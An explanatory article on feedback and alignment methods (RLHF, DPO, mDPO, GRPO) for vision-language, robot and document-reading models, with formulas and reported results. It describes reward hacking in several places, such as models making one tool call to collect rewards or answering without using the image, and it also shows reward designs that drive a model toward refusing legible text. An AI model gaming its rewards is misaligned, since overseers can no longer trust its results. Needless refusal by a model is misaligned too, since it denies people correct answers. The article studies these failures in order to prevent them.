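# Feedback and alignment methods for embodied, robotic and document-understanding AI models

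## How image and video models are aligned, and what changes for pages and robots

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images or video together with text and produces text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, answer questions about charts and transcribe scanned pages. A vision-language-action model (VLA) builds on a VLM to control a robot. It takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", and produces the robot's motions.

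Developers first train both kinds of model to imitate examples. Many then add a feedback stage, in which the model produces outputs, a person or program rates them, and training makes the better-rated ones more likely. Researchers developed the main methods for this stage on text-only chatbots and began adapting them to questions about images in 2023. The methods are harder to apply to reading documents, planning household tasks and controlling robot arms, because feedback on these tasks is more difficult to obtain or trust.

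The literature calls this stage "alignment" and uses the word loosely. *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, lists among the goals of alignment fewer hallucinations (statements that the image, video or page does not support), better conversation, safety, stronger reasoning and higher overall performance. Of the 19 public datasets in the survey's table, nine deal only with hallucination, and only one, a mixed collection called MM-RLHF, lists safety among its subjects. A paper that reports a better "aligned" VLM therefore usually means that the model's statements match the picture more closely. Most of these papers don't address whether the model would help someone do harm.

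### What the models produce

LLaVA, an open VLM on which much of the early research ran, has a simple design. An image encoder turns the picture into a set of vectors, a single linear layer converts those vectors into the format of the language model's word representations, and the language model writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to an input $x$ is the product of these steps, or in logarithms a sum:

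$$\log \pi(y\mid x)=\sum_i \log p(y_i\mid x,\,y_{<i})$$

The symbol $\pi$ stands for the policy, the usual name for the model being trained, viewed as a rule that turns observations into outputs or actions. Most feedback methods for VLMs depend on the policy.

Some VLAs provide it too. OpenVLA, an open robot model, divides each dimension of a movement into bins and predicts the bins as tokens, so it trains with the usual language-model loss, the negative log-likelihood of the recorded action. π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, and the smaller SmolVLA use flow matching instead. As *Benchmarking Without Teaching* (2026) explains, training mixes a recorded window of actions $A$ with random noise $\eta$ to get $A^t=(1-t)A+t\eta$, and teaches a network to predict the direction $\eta-A$ from the mixture and the robot's observations. To act, the model starts from pure noise at $t=1$ and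 follows the predicted directions back to $t=0$ to produce a usable movement.

Generating movements this way is attractive because a task often has several good solutions. *Online Evolution Strategy for Flow-Matching VLA Policies via Self-Supervised Trajectory Distribution Optimization* (2026) gives the example of an object that a robot can grasp from different poses or approach along different paths. The drawback is that the procedure never computes how probable the finished movement was.

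### Three stages of training

A survey by Yu and colleagues divides VLM training into three stages. Pretraining uses simple image-caption pairs to match the model's representation of images to its representation of language. Supervised fine-tuning then uses high-quality example dialogues to teach the model to follow instructions and answer in the expected form. Alignment comes last, though Yu and colleagues complained in early 2025 that most leading VLMs still skipped it.

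The fine-tuning examples themselves cause problems. LLaVA's developers gave captions and object positions to a text-only version of GPT-4, which wrote 150,000 items of dialogue about pictures it could not see. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, point out that some of this text does not match the images and that automatic filters cannot easily remove it. Imitation also gives the model only examples to copy. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, argue that without negative feedback a model cannot learn the exact boundary between description and invention. Their human raters found obvious hallucinations in 45.9 per cent of answers from GPT-4V, then the most advanced VLM.

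### From human comparisons to a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds people's judgments of a model's answers to its training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard method. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person marks the better one. The two answers and the person's choice form a preference pair. People often find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

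The next step turns choices into scores. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, assumes that every answer has a hidden score $r$ and that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability

$$p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give even odds, a lead of one point gives a 73 per cent chance of winning, and a lead of three points gives 95 per cent.

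A reward model is a network that estimates $r$. Developers often make one by taking the fine-tuned model and adding a layer that outputs a single number. They then train it so that chosen answers $y_w$ outscore rejected answers $y_l$:

$$\mathcal{L}_R=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

After that the reward model stands in for the human judge and can score answers that nobody has read. Reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards high scores, with a restraint:

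$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

The second term measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of this penalty. The penalty is needed because a reward model is accurate only for answers like those in its training data. Without the penalty, the policy can drift towards strange outputs that the reward model overrates, or collapse into a few high-scoring answers. Raising the score without achieving what it is meant to measure is called reward hacking.

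The usual algorithm for this step, proximal policy optimization (PPO), takes a lot of memory and compute because it needs not only the policy but also the frozen reference, the reward model and a value model that predicts how much reward to expect.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning loop. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result: the policy that maximises the penalised objective above has the exact form

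$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

This takes the reference model's probabilities and tilts them towards answers with high reward. The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible answer, so computing it is impractical. But solving the equation for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

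and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. $Z(x)$ is the same in both, so it cancels. What remains depends on nothing but the policy and its frozen copy. Let $s_\theta(y)$ be the log-ratio of the probabilities that the two give to an answer:

$$s_\theta(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The DPO loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s_\theta(y_w)-s_\theta(y_l)\,]\big)\right]$$

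For a VLM, $x$ includes the picture. For a robot, researchers can sum the same log-ratios over all the steps of an attempt. Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with the most weight on pairs that the current model ranks in the wrong order. Training without this weighting could make the language model degenerate.

Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins (2025), in *Aligning Large Vision-Language Models by Deep Reinforcement Learning and Direct Preference Optimization*, compare reinforcement learning with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO takes less compute and is more stable, but it needs explicit preference data and cannot easily combine several kinds of reward. Reinforcement learning can combine them, but it needs more components and can fail in more ways.

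### Comparisons about pictures

Sun and colleagues built LLaVA-RLHF, by their account the first successful use of RLHF on an image model. They collected 10,000 human comparisons for about $3,000. They instructed crowdworkers to choose the answer with fewer hallucinations, and to consider helpfulness only when the two answers tied on hallucination.

Reward hacking appeared in the preliminary runs. The reward model started from a fine-tuned VLM with the same weak link between words and images as the policy, so it sometimes missed invented details. The remedy was to give the reward model five human captions of the image or a written rationale for the correct answer. If the policy mentions a dog and none of the captions does, the reward model no longer has to rely on its own reading of the image. The reward also included penalties for wrong choices on questions with a known answer and for length,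 since longer answers tended to contain more hallucinations.

On LLaVA-Bench, where GPT-4 grades a model's answers relative to GPT-4's own text-only answers, the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-RLHF scored 94.1, up from 86.3 after fine-tuning alone. On MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 questions that the team wrote to expose hallucination, it improved on other models by 60 per cent. One of the paper's own examples suggests some caution about these grades. Asked the gender of a motorcycle's rider in a picture where nobody is riding, the earlier models answered "woman" and "man". LLaVA-RLHF noted that the motorcycle was parked, but then speculated at some length about the absent rider. The RLHF-V researchers found GPT-4 unreliable at detecting hallucinations on MMHal-Bench, so they had people check the answers. LLaVA-RLHF still hallucinated in 65.6 per cent of them, compared with 70.8 per cent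 for LLaVA.

People often disagree about which of two long image descriptions is better, because each gets something right and something else wrong. Even a clear choice does not identify the words that decided it, and the chosen description may still contain errors. For RLHF-V, Yu and colleagues therefore asked annotators to rewrite the false segments of a model's description and leave the rest alone. The original and corrected text form a preference pair that differs only where the model was wrong. The 1,400 resulting examples averaged 64 words, with 2.65 corrected segments each. Wrong objects made up 41 per cent of the corrections, wrong positions 20 per cent and wrong numbers 16.5 per cent.

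The training loss is DPO with extra weight on the corrected words. In place of the plain sum of log-probabilities, it scores an answer as

$$\log\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{y_i\in y_u}\log p(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})+\gamma\sum_{y_i\in y_c}\log p(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})\Big]$$

where $y_u$ are the unchanged tokens, $y_c$ the corrected ones, $\gamma$ is greater than 1, and $N=|y_u|+\gamma|y_c|$ keeps long answers from gaining an advantage.

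On Object HalBench, a test of detailed image descriptions, the share of answers that mention a non-existent object fell from 50.5 to 12.2 per cent, slightly below GPT-4V's 13.6. The 34.8 per cent reduction in the paper's abstract matches a narrower measure, object errors on the team's own set of 146 human-checked questions, which fell from 33.6 to 21.9 per cent. Errors of any kind still appeared in 55.5 per cent of answers on that set, down from 74.7. Human feedback accounts for only part of the improvement. The team also reduced hallucination by fine-tuning on a human-labelled question-answering dataset and by no longer randomly cropping the training images, because a crop can cut out an object that the text mentions.

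Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *mDPO*, trained Bunny, a 3-billion-parameter VLM, with DPO on 10,000 preference pairs about images, then repeated the training with all the images removed. The model trained without images did about as well on MMHal-Bench, perhaps slightly better. DPO compares two texts, so a model can meet the DPO objective by learning which kind of text tends to be preferred, without learning anything about how the text relates to the image.

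Their remedy keeps the answer fixed and changes the image. For an answer $y_w$ that suits image $m_w$, they create a worse image $m_l$ and add the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CoPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m_w,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid m_w,q)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m_l,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid m_l,q)}\right)$$

with $q$ the question. The words are identical on both sides, so only the picture can tell them apart. For $m_l$, randomly cropping less than 20 per cent of the original image worked best. Cropping does here on purpose what the RLHF-V researchers wanted to avoid: it breaks the match between image and text.

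The standard DPO loss rewards a gap between the chosen and the rejected answer, but this gap can widen while both become less likely. To counter this, mDPO adds a third term, $-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m_w,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid m_w,q)}-\delta\big)$ with $\delta=0$ by default, which pushes the chosen answer to stay at least as probable as it was at the start of training. The full mDPO loss is the sum of the three terms.

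| Model and training | MMHal-Bench: answers with hallucinations | Object HalBench: answers with hallucinations | AMBER: share of objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny 3B, before | 58% | 43.0% | 75.6% |
| with DPO | 56% | 44.3% | 74.1% |
| with mDPO | 42% | 27.0% | 67.4% |
| LLaVA 7B, before | 57% | 54.7% | 51.8% |
| with DPO | 65% | 49.0% | 55.1% |
| with mDPO | 54% | 35.7% | 52.4% |

Plain DPO did almost nothing for Bunny on these two hallucination tests and made LLaVA worse on one of them. mDPO improved both models. Bunny's coverage fell by eight points, which Wang and colleagues call minor but is not trivial, and part of that model's gain may come from saying less. LLaVA shows no such loss against its starting point, so saying less cannot fully explain the improvements. Other researchers have since applied image-contrast losses to charts.

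Preference training of this kind is still in use. *DA-DPO* (2026), which adjusts DPO for the difficulty of each pair, reports that the hallucination rate on AMBER fell from 35.7 to 28.0 for the same LLaVA model. Preference training often reduces general ability as well, and the paper also reports this loss, though it is smaller than with standard DPO.

Video models also make errors about actions and their order. *CounterVid* (2026) applies the mDPO idea to video almost unchanged. It generates counterfactual videos and trains with equal weight on two kinds of pair: a grounded and a hallucinated answer for the same video, and the real and counterfactual videos for the same answer. A model that ignores its video input assigns the answer nearly the same likelihood with either video, which keeps the loss high until the model starts using the video. There is less work on video than on still images.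 *Factorized Learning for Temporally Grounded Video-Language Models* (2025) called preference learning for video underexplored, and extended it to cover the time interval an answer refers to as well as the wording.

### Rewards that a program can check

Human comparisons are slow to collect. Nguyen and colleagues cite one dataset that took 58 annotators and domain experts two months. When a question has a known answer, a program can score the model's response with a fixed check, and this score is called a verifiable reward. For image questions, *HopChain* (2026) gives the simplest form, which is 1 if the model's answer is equivalent to the correct one and 0 otherwise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes training on such rewards as the dominant approach for reasoning models and agents, and says preference methods are still used to make assistants helpful and harmless.

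The algorithm most closely associated with this shift is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. For each prompt the policy writes a group of $G$ answers, each answer $i$ receives a reward $r_i$, and its advantage (how much better it turned out than expected) is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

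If the policy writes eight answers and two are right, the mean reward is 0.25, each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token in the right answers and lowers it in the wrong ones, with a limit on the size of each update and a penalty for drift from the reference model. Using the group's average instead of PPO's value model saves a lot of memory.

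GRPO does not require a verifiable reward. The original experiments used a learned reward model, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, made the combination of GRPO and rule-based checks famous.

The method learns nothing from a group whose answers all earn the same reward, because every advantage is then zero, as *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (2026) notes for video. With five answers per prompt, 94 per cent of groups contain both successes and failures if the model succeeds half the time, but only about 23 per cent do if it succeeds once in twenty tries.

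Researchers have extended verifiable rewards to reading text in images, counting objects and locating them. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) points out that these rewards work only when the right answer is already known. For open-ended answers, some groups now write rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge model checks one by one. *V-Rubrics* (2026) uses about 50,000 examples annotated with rubrics, whose criteria include visual faithfulness.

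The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba trained a family of open VLMs. After supervised fine-tuning on about 1.2 million samples, the smaller models learned from the outputs of stronger ones, using text alone. Reinforcement learning followed in two parts. The first used about 30,000 queries in mathematics, coding, visual puzzles and similar tasks with checkable solutions. The team removed any image question that a preliminary model failed in all 16 attempts, and any question that the model under training solved more than 90 per cent of the time, because neither kind would teach it much.

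The second part covers image questions, captions, text recognition and document parsing, which means turning a page image into structured text. Fixed rules score the answers that can be checked automatically, and a judge model compares the rest with a reference. The report says the rules are precise and resist reward hacking, and that the judge avoids penalizing valid answers for unusual formatting. *ASTERISM* (2026) finds that recent models commonly combine verifiable and preference-based rewards in this way.

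Reward hacking still occurred when the Qwen team trained its models to use image tools. Early versions learned to make a single tool call whatever the task, which was enough to earn the rewards for a correct answer and coherent reasoning. The team added a third reward that compares the number of calls with an estimate of how many the task needs.

Verifiable rewards also leave open the problem that mDPO exposed, because checking the final answer does not show whether the image contributed to it. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter VLM on geometry questions, once with the real diagrams and once with a blank grey canvas instead. When tested with real images, the model trained on diagrams gained 23.8 percentage points, and the model trained on blank canvases gained 12.5, about half as much. At 7 billion parameters, training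 on blank canvases produced 78 per cent of the gain from training on real diagrams.

Longer training with real images did not reliably improve performance either. Over 400 steps with a trainable image encoder, the small model's geometry accuracy rose from 17.5 to about 44 per cent, but its accuracy at locating named points in a plot fell from 45.5 to about 41 per cent, a decline that testing only geometry would have missed.

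The proposed solution is to train on tasks that a model cannot solve without the image. Ye and colleagues drew scenes of labelled points and asked, for instance, for the horizontal position of the lowest one. A twin scene moves that point sideways, which changes the answer but not the question. With the ordinary GRPO reward, a 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 42.5 to 87.5 per cent on scenes denser than any in its training, while a grey-canvas control showed essentially none of the improvement. The gains carried over to separately built point-locating tasks, though coordinate plots are very different from real scenes such as a cluttered kitchen. Qwen's developers took a similar but cruder precaution, discarding mathematics problems that a model could solve without the picture.

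### What pages and robots change

All of these methods assume that someone can easily judge an output soon after the model produces it. Document and robotics tasks make this harder in several ways.

- A page has several correct transcriptions. The same table can appear in different markup, and a page with a sidebar allows more than one reading order, so an exact comparison with one reference text can penalise a correct answer.
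- A robot's error may show late and may be irreversible. A slightly poor grip can end in a broken glass half a minute later, and a single score for the whole attempt does not identify the grip as the cause.
- The camera may miss the outcome. If the robot's arm hides the object at the decisive moment, the video cannot settle whether the task succeeded.
- Real attempts are slow and costly. DeepSeekMath sampled 64 answers per question, whereas 64 attempts at a two-minute task would occupy one robot for more than two hours, before anyone has reset the scene.
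- Many robot policies give no simple probability for an action. DPO and GRPO work by raising and lowering $\log\pi(y\mid x)$, and a flow-matching VLA does not supply that number directly, so developers have to approximate it or find another way to use the feedback.

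## Preference pairs and refusal rewards against invented text in documents

Transcribing a page resembles describing a photograph, and a model can hallucinate in both tasks. Methods from image question answering therefore transfer with few changes, but researchers were slow to try them. In their survey *Multimodal Large Language Models for Text-rich Image Understanding*, Fu, Guan and colleagues (2025) described preference training for document reasoning as under-explored. They also gave a reason to expect it to help. During fine-tuning, a model predicts each token from correct text, but in use it continues from its own output, so an early mistake leads to situations that training never covered. The problem grows with output length, so it affects page transcriptions in particular because they are long.

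### Ranking whole transcriptions

In *DharmaOCR*, Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) report what they believe is the first use of DPO for optical character recognition (OCR), the conversion of page images into text. Their models read printed, handwritten and legal pages in Brazilian Portuguese and return the header, margin, footer and main text as separate fields. The team first fine-tuned five open VLMs on nearly 40,000 pages, then built preference pairs from the results.

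Four of the fine-tuned models each transcribed 23,726 documents. The reference transcription from the training data served as a fifth candidate for each document. Three large models had written the references, and people had checked a sample. Five candidates make ten possible pairs per document, or 237,260 in total.

A much larger VLM, Qwen3-VL-235B, scored every candidate from 0 to 1,000 on completeness, precision, formatting and use of the four fields, and the team averaged the four scores. They had tried a second judge, Gemma 3 27B, but discarded its scores after people read both judges' explanations and found Qwen's more faithful to the page. Three rules then decided which pairs to keep:

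- If both candidates score below 800, the pair goes, because neither is worth imitating.
- If the better one scores from 800 up to 900, the other must trail it by at least 400 points.
- If the better one scores 900 or more, a gap of 200 is enough.

Only 49,170 pairs, about 21 per cent, remained. The rules require a wide gap because DPO's upward and downward updates counteract each other when the two texts are nearly the same.

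Suppose the five candidate transcriptions of a page score 950, 930, 880, 860 and 300, the last because the model got stuck repeating a line. Of the ten possible pairs, the six that compare good transcriptions with each other all fail the gap rule. The remaining four each compare a good transcription with the repetitive one. On a page like this, DPO strongly trains the model to avoid gross failures but doesn't train it to prefer a perfect transcription over one with a misread digit.

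The team mainly targeted gross failures. A language model that repeats a phrase becomes more likely to repeat it again, and it can continue until it hits the limit on output length, 8,192 tokens in these tests. In one example, the transcription of a page from a judicial gazette degenerates into the line "São Paulo, 74 (217) - 229" over and over. Cardoso and colleagues estimate that replacing such runs with requests of average length would have cut total processing time by 4, 10 and 42 per cent on three sets of documents. They deliberately kept outputs stuck in repetition among the rejected examples.

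| Model | Score after fine-tuning | Score with DPO | Stuck pages after fine-tuning | Stuck pages with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| olmOCR-2 7B | 0.928 | 0.927 | 1.01% | 0.40% |
| Nanonets-OCR2 3B | 0.917 | 0.921 | 1.61% | 0.20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.904 | 0.906 | 1.61% | 1.01% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 0.819 | 0.793 | 3.23% | 1.41% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.640 | 0.654 | 16.13% | 4.03% |

The score averages character-level similarity and a measure of matching word sequences. Repetition fell for all five models, but the percentages are less precise than they look because the benchmark has only 496 pages. The paper's headline reduction of 87.6 per cent, for Nanonets-OCR2, is a fall from eight stuck pages to one. Gemma's fall from 80 pages to 20 is stronger evidence. For olmOCR-2, the paper elsewhere gives 0.60 per cent after DPO, a difference of one page.

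DPO hardly changed accuracy, except that the small Qwen model became noticeably less accurate. Fine-tuning had already produced most of the accuracy gain, raising olmOCR-2's score from 0.823 to 0.928. But it had also raised the small Qwen model's repetition rate from 0.60 to 3.23 per cent, so in that case DPO was partly repairing damage from fine-tuning. Cardoso and colleagues attribute DPO's effect to its ability to make an entire bad response less likely, whereas fine-tuning only makes correct tokens more likely, one at a time. Their results are good evidence that DPO reduces runaway repetition, but much weaker evidence about subtler inventions, such as a plausible but wrong surname, because the benchmark does not count these separately.

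### A chart and its altered twin

Ranking two texts for the same page also lets the model ignore the image, a weakness that mDPO exposed. Charts allow a direct remedy because a program draws them, so changing one number in the plotting code changes one known fact in the picture.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning More from Less*, used this property in ChartCF, a training method built on counterfactual charts, which are copies altered just enough to change the answer to a question. In their simplest example, the question is which of two bars is higher. The answer is A in the original chart, and shortening bar A produces a chart that looks almost the same but has the answer B. To make such pairs, the team took 10,000 synthetic charts with their code, picked one question for each, and had GPT-5 edit only the parts of the code that determined the answer.

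Training adds two losses. The text loss is ordinary DPO, which trains the model to prefer A to B given the original chart. The image loss follows mDPO, with the altered chart as the worse image, and trains the model to assign A a higher probability with the original chart than with the altered one. The altered chart contradicts A by design, whereas the random crop used in mDPO may not remove what the answer depends on. B, the rejected answer, is also harder to dismiss than an ordinary hallucination because it is true of a very similar chart.

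Training with ChartCF on 4,000 of the pairs took about 40 minutes on eight GPUs. It raised Qwen2.5-VL 7B from 61.4 to 68.9 per cent on CharXiv, a benchmark of charts from scientific papers. Fine-tuning the same model on 300,000 question-answer examples from the dataset that supplied the charts gave 67.4 per cent. The gap was wider on questions that need reasoning, where ChartCF reached 44.4 per cent and the large fine-tuning run reached 40.2, slightly below the original model's 41.2. Applying ChartCF after the large run gave 74.2 per cent overall, better than either alone.

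Models that started stronger gained less. Qwen3-VL 8B rose from 73.6 to 75.4 on CharXiv and lost 0.2 points on ChartQA, an older benchmark. On a synthetic test from the same source as the 300,000 examples, fine-tuning on those examples remained slightly better for two of the three models.

Qwen2.5-VL scored higher when it was trained to tell the original charts from the altered ones than when it was fine-tuned on both as ordinary examples. Ordinary fine-tuning on the 4,000 original charts gave 65.9 per cent, and adding the 4,000 altered charts in the same way gave 65.1. Both losses in the full method contributed, since the result fell to 66.7 without the image loss and to 67.4 without the text loss.

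Training on the least similar half of the chart pairs raised the model's accuracy to 69.3 per cent, while training on the most similar half left it at 61.8, about where it started, even though nearly identical charts might be expected to teach the finest distinctions. Bao and colleagues therefore kept only the 4,000 least similar pairs, and they conclude that pairs that are too hard act as noise. Another cause may be that they froze the image encoder during training. If the encoder turns two charts into almost the same vectors, the language model has little difference to learn from. Accuracy with the full set of pairs also fell, from 67.1 to 64.6 per cent, when GPT-5 added irrelevant differences in colours and unrelated data points.

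The method requires a chart's plotting code. Scanned reports don't include that code, and recovering it would be a separate research problem.

### Text that nobody can read

DharmaOCR and ChartCF both train a model to give the right answer when the image contains it. Blur, glare and creases in real scans can make text unreadable, so the right output is sometimes a gap.

VLMs tend to fill in text they cannot read. The language model inside a VLM chooses each token based partly on the image and partly on the text so far, and when the image offers little evidence, it relies mostly on patterns learned in training. This works well for a word like "Beau__ful", because only one common word fits. But the first four digits of an invoice number don't help predict the next four. The model still has to assign probabilities to the possible continuations, and it usually picks a digit.

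Training reinforces the habit of inventing text. *Seeing is Believing?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that pretraining data contains few labeled examples of damaged pages, and that developers generally assume clean input when they fine-tune for OCR. The training data therefore includes many fields with an answer and very few that should be left blank.

He and colleagues built a benchmark, KIE-HVQA, to measure the problem, with 2,000 training samples and 400 test questions about identity cards, invoices, prescriptions and similar documents. Some of the material comes from existing collections, and some from card and document templates that GPT-4o generated and the team filled with fictional details. The team located the individual characters of each answer, blurred or covered some of them, and had several VLMs judge which remained visible. The resulting pixel-level labels class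 each character as clear, partly hidden but recognisable, or unrecognisable. The model should copy clear characters, include partly hidden ones in its answer but report them as unclear, and replace unrecognisable ones with a space. If the "e" in "Beautiful" is partly hidden and the "ti" completely covered, the right answer is "Beau", two spaces and "ful", even though a reader could guess the word.

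The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL 7B on examples with written-out reasoning, then applied GRPO. The reward compares three things with the labels: the characters the model listed as clear, those it listed as unclear, and its final answer. Each comparison uses

$$\text{similarity}=1-\frac{\text{edit distance}}{\text{length of the longer string}}$$

where edit distance is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one string into the other. The reward is a weighted sum of the three similarities, and in the full formula it shrinks when the model miscounts the characters in a class.

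The trained model averaged 58.1 per cent on the benchmark, compared with 30.2 for GPT-4o and 35.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the outside models. Fine-tuning alone had already reached 52.2, so the refusal reward accounts for about six points. The comparison with outside models is biased in the method's favour because the benchmark scores the same three quantities as the reward, and one of its main sources, the WildReceipt collection of receipts, also supplied training data. On ordinary OCR tests with undamaged images, the model did about as well as before, so the training did not make it too cautious about legible text.

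The most useful result is that whether reinforcement learning helped depended on the design of the reward. A reward with all three parts raised the score on unclear characters from 57.3 after fine-tuning to 61.3. Rewarding only the final answer lowered it to 54.1, and rewarding only the clear characters lowered it to 44.2.

### Scoring half an invoice number

For example, suppose an invoice carries the number 40718352 and a stain hides the last four digits. A model could output a full guess (40716290), a partial reading (4071 followed by four blanks) or a blanket refusal (eight blanks). The table gives the score of each output under four possible rewards, assuming that each guessed digit has a one-in-ten chance of being right.

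| Reward | Full guess (average) | Partial reading | Blanket refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the exact printed number, otherwise 0 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 for the exact number, −1 for anything else, 0 for refusing | −0.9998 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 per right digit, −1 per wrong digit, 0 per blank | 0.8 | 4 | 0 |
| Similarity to "4071" plus four blanks | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The first reward is the usual exact-match check, which does not penalize guessing. A developer who wants to discourage guessing might switch to the second, which scores refusal highest and the honest partial reading lowest.

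The damage spreads to legible text. If a model reads a field correctly with probability $p$, answering earns $p-(1-p)=2p-1$ on average, so it beats refusing only when $p$ exceeds one half. Take a number in small but perfectly clear print that the model currently gets right 40 per cent of the time. Answering earns −0.2 and refusing earns 0, so GRPO makes refusal more likely, although practice might have taught the model to read the number. Once every sampled output is a refusal, the rewards are all equal and learning stops. A harsher penalty makes this worse. If a wrong answer costs $c$ points, answering pays only when

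$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

which for a three-point penalty is 75 per cent.

The last two rewards in the table avoid the trap by giving credit for the legible part. Similarity alone is still flawed because it gives the full guess and the blanket refusal the same score. KIE-HVQA's separate score for clear characters breaks the tie in favour of the guess, because the refusal omits four readable digits. An accounts department would probably prefer the refusal, since a blank prompts someone to check the page, whereas a wrong number may go unnoticed. Edit distance counts an invented digit and a missing one as equal errors.

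### Reading uncertainty from inside the model

Another approach is to leave the model unchanged and look for signs that its answer is unreliable. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025) trained probes, small classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer is correct. Each layer of a VLM produces a vector, called a hidden state, for every token. For each layer, the team averaged the hidden states of the answer's tokens and trained a separate probe on the result. The five best probes then voted on whether to withhold the answer.

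They measured success with effective reliability, which, like the second reward in the table, adds a point for each right answer, subtracts a point for each wrong one and counts withheld answers as zero. The total is then averaged over all questions. Qwen2.5-VL 7B scored −0.164 on OCRBench v2, a broad test of text reading, when its prompt told it to answer "I don't know" if uncertain, which it almost never did. Refusing every question would have scored 0. Sampling five answers and checking how well they agreed raised the score to 0.120, a copy of the model fine-tuned to judge answers reached 0.211, and the probes reached 0.231. Since the model's accuracy was about 42 per cent, even perfect decisions about when to withhold could not have scored more than about 0.42.

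On three of the four datasets, the signal was strongest in the middle layers and faded towards the output. Yao and colleagues take this as support for earlier findings that alignment training makes the final layers a less reliable guide to confidence. If so, part of the problem with blurred text is that the model contains information about its own uncertainty that does not reach the answer.

The accuracy of probes depends heavily on their training data. Probes trained on a set of charts, maps and web pages made the right decision in only 54 per cent of cases on the other three datasets. Checking agreement between samples, which needs no training, was right in 68 per cent. Probes trained on the more varied OCRBench v2 were right in 67 per cent of cases, compared with 63 per cent for the agreement check.

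The probes and the KIE-HVQA reward have complementary strengths, though their results can't be compared directly because the two papers use different tests. A probe classifies an answer as a whole, so on the stained invoice it could block the invented number but would also discard the readable 4071, which the GRPO model can return. The probe's advantage is that the model isn't trained to get past it, whereas a model trained with reinforcement learning will exploit errors in its reward.

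### Right answers from the wrong page

In a long document, a model can take the right answer from the wrong place, even when the text is legible. For example, a model asked for a company's current debt might use the figure from last year's accounts and be right only because the debt did not change. A reward that checks only the answer would reinforce this mistake.

Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DocR1*, therefore reward a model for identifying the pages that support its answer. The model writes out its reasoning, marks every page true or false for relevance, and then answers. The GRPO reward adds three parts, each worth at most 1: one for the correct format, one for the answer's similarity to the reference, and one for the pages. If $P$ is the set of pages the model marked as relevant and $G$ the correct set, the page reward is

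$$r_{\text{page}}=\frac{2\,|P\cap G|}{|P|+|G|}$$

This reward is the F1 score, which falls when the model misses a relevant page or marks an irrelevant one as relevant. Xiong and colleagues chose it over simple accuracy to prevent reward hacking. In one of their examples, the evidence is on page 7 of 20. A model that marks every page irrelevant has an accuracy of 95 per cent but an F1 score of 0. Marking every page relevant scores about 0.10, and marking page 7 and one other scores 0.67. The reward is also 0 if the number of marks differs from the number of pages.

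Training Qwen2.5-VL 7B on 4,800 examples raised its average over seven multi-page benchmarks from 52.4 to 59.4. In the paper's separate runs, plain GRPO on the same data, with no page reward, accounted for 3.7 points of that gain. Adding page selection and its reward brought another 1.9, and training on single pages before long documents brought the last 1.3. The page reward raised the score on questions that span several charts from 54.3 to 61.5 but slightly lowered scores on two of the seven benchmarks.

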